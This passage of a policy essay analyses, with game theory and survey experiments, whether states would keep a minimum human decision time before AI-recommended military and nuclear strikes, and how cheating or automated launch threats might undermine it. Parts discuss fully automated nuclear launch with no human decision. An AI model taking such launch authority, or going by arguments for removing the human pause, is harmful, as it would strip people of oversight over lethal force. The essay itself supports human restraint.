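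The case for speed is strongest in single engagements. A ship that waits may sink, and CNAS noted that the side that attacks effectively first usually wins missile combat at sea. A could normally still punish B after losing a ship, but that would be too late for the crew. No government will ask its sailors to accept the threat of later punishment as protection, which is another reason to exempt missile defence.

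The pace of the Iran campaign is the best evidence about whole operations. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, found in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that the United States and Israel hit more targets per day in the opening days than in any of their other campaigns in recent decades. The daily number was about twice that of the first days of Israel's bombing of Gaza in October 2023. According to a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, AI gave the United States an advantage in tempo but reduced human deliberation almost to nothing.

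Tempo is different from the time spent on each decision. The fixed targets could have waited. According to White House figures reported by Klare, the 13,000 targets included 1,450 industrial sites, or about 11 percent. The list also included 1,500 air-defence targets, where speed can matter more because some launchers move and all can shoot.

Successful surprise attacks also tend to be planned well in advance. Israel planned and rehearsed for a long time before it destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning of the 1967 war, and Japan prepared its attack on Pearl Harbor for months. A rule that made commanders wait an hour after a recommendation would not have hindered either attack. The gain from cheating on a minimum decision time is therefore usually smaller than the gain from surprise. For operations that a state plans in advance, the gain from cheating is closer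 to 2.5 than to 4.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a study of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, gives a best estimate of 29 percent for the share that were either pre-emptive or preventive. Only pre-emptive wars start mainly because a state expects an attack and wants to strike first. A preventive war aims to stop a rival from growing stronger over years, so an hour's delay would hardly affect it. The share of pre-emptive wars alone must therefore be below 29 percent, unless none of the wars were preventive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching guide, argues that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the losses from war, but that even small advantages reduce the range of settlements both sides would accept and so can contribute to wars with other causes.

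The result was similarly modest in Payne's simulated nuclear crises between language models, where the state in the aggressor's role won 56 percent of the time and the lead changed hands in 81 percent of the 21 games. With so few games, 56 percent is hard to distinguish from an even chance, and it measures how often the aggressor won, not whether deciding faster helped.

With nuclear weapons, what a state gains by breaking the rule depends mainly on whether its victim could retaliate. If the victim could, striking a few minutes sooner gains the attacker very little and exposes it to destruction, so mutual restraint is much better. If the attacker believed it could destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons, those few minutes might matter more than anything else in the war.

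What states believe matters here as much as what is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) predicts that people will overrate a new technology at first, then often trust it too little after accidents, and finally judge it about right. In the first period, two governments could overestimate the advantage of faster software and treat an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma.

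### Rivals with unequal forces

So far A and B have had the same payoffs, but waiting is usually worse for one side than the other. In this example, the cheater's payoff is still 2.5, but A has submarines that would survive an attack, while most of B's missiles are in silos. Waiting when the other side does not gives A 0.8 but still gives B 0.

With these numbers, A is willing to wait if it thinks B is at least 29 percent likely to comply, whereas B needs that likelihood to be at least 67 percent for A. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to comply, A would wait and B would not. But A can predict that B will be fast, in which case A gets 1 by being fast and only 0.8 by waiting, so it stops waiting as well. One state that needs a lot of assurance is therefore enough to end the agreement, even if the other has little to fear.

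An equal minimum wait can also put the state with weaker sensors at a disadvantage. Suppose both states want to strike a missile launcher that will drive away at 11.30. A's satellites find it at 10.00 and B's drones find it at 10.40, and in both cases the software recommends a strike at once. With a one-hour minimum, A can fire at 11.00, but B must wait until 11.40, when the launcher will have gone. A shorter wait for B would correct this, but A's generals would probably object, and B would have to admit that its sensors were worse.

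Horowitz expects countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to take greater risks with nuclear automation. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted than the United States, and that Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers fits this pattern. A government that fears losing a fast conventional war could also move towards launch on warning, or towards giving junior commanders advance authority to launch. He adds that autocratic leaders who distrust their own soldiers may prefer machines. He acknowledges that there is almost no direct evidence for any of this, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

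The side with the fastest forces would lose an advantage, so it also has a reason to refuse, as most of the great powers did in 1907. An agreement therefore has to satisfy both that government and a rival that fears what would happen while it waited.

### Giving up the delay to make a threat

A state might also break the rule publicly to threaten a rival. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who hands a nuclear launch to a computer, with no delay and no human decision, is similarly trying to force the rival to back down.

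In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such threats would work. People in Britain read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

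The table compares reactions to the automated threat with reactions to the ordinary one.

| Who took part | Expected Russia to carry out the threat | Wanted to back down | Expected an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 percentage points more likely | More willing | 13 points more likely |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | More likely | No clear difference | More likely |
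| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference, about 39 percent for both | Support for defying Putin 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first group read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed that strong wording for the later groups. This change may explain why the second group showed no clear difference in willingness to back down.

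The automated threat made more of the politicians want to back down, which is odd because it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive a retreat from one. The experiment did not test either explanation. Even in the first survey, 42 to 47 percent of citizens still supported crossing Putin's line despite the automated threat.

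*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter article by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. In the full results, however, only the first group clearly showed both effects. All respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would struggle to prove this, and NATO might suspect a bluff. Horowitz argues elsewhere that leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, which gives them a strong reason not to build such a system.

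The experiment still shows a motive that the payoff tables leave out. A leader making an automated threat hopes never to fire and needs everyone to know that the delay is gone, whereas someone who cheats in secret wants to fire first. Inspection does not help against such a threat, because the state announces the violation itself. A minimum decision time could at least make the announcement a clear breach, so that other governments could respond before anyone fired.

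### Making it safer to wait

The threat to abandon the rule for good after one violation is harsher than it needs to be. If B suspends the rule for only *n* rounds after catching A, A keeps the rule when

2*q* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *dⁿ*) ≥ 1.

When *d* is 0.9, a suspension of two rounds is enough if B catches half of all violations, and eight rounds are enough if it catches a tenth. A temporary suspension also lets the agreement recover from an honest mistake. But A could invent a violation by B just before attacking and claim that the rule no longer applied. The parties could require a day's notice, sent through their hotline, before any suspension took effect.

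A narrow exception for self-defence makes waiting less dangerous. If it raises a slow state's payoff against a fast one from 0 to 0.5, and the cheater's payoff stays at 2.5, the trust each side needs falls from two-thirds to one-half. The exception could let a state shoot down incoming weapons at once but still require it to wait before striking the other's territory. A false alarm would then waste some interceptors instead of starting a war. A state that relies on vulnerable silos would find this inadequate, because a large attack could overwhelm its interceptors.

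Such a state needs forces that can survive an attack. If better protection also lowered the cheater's payoff from 2.5 to 2, complying would make sense for each side if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that the other would comply. Schelling noted that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on disarmament, because the number of missiles left after a first strike is what matters. A treaty allowing more missiles might then be safer than one allowing fewer, which fits Podvig's modelling of smaller arsenals.

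A state can also gain by visibly weakening its ability to attack by surprise. In Schelling's game with *h* at 0.5, suppose A sees a 60 percent chance that B will attack. Attacking is worth 0.2 to A and waiting only 0.1, so A attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, which leaves both with 0. If A clearly could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 to it, so it would wait and keep the 0.1. A could reduce its ability to surprise B by basing strike aircraft farther from B's border, where B could see that they would take longer to arrive.

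Schelling also thought that the richer side might sensibly pay for the other's warning system. He compared the rivals to two distrustful partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the other can't pay for it. Podvig's worry that officers may trust a better system too much also applies here. Schelling warned that some improvements could lead states to accept more false alarms.

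The simplest remedy is for a state to wait whether or not its rival does. The original payoffs leave out the harm from mistakes that a pause would have caught, such as bombing the wrong building or misreading an exercise. If these mistakes lower a fast state's payoff by an average of 1.2 points per round, it gets 2.8 instead of 4 against a slow rival, and −0.2 instead of 1 against a fast one. A slow state still gets 3 against a slow rival and 0 against a fast one. Waiting is then better for A whatever B does, so A doesn't need to inspect anything.

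White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that automated decisions make deception and runaway crises more likely, and that commanders must build in restraint before fighting starts. A unilateral delay is worth as much as 1.2 points only if officers find enough errors while they wait. An armed force could measure this in exercises by planting errors in the software's recommendations and counting how many the officers catch.
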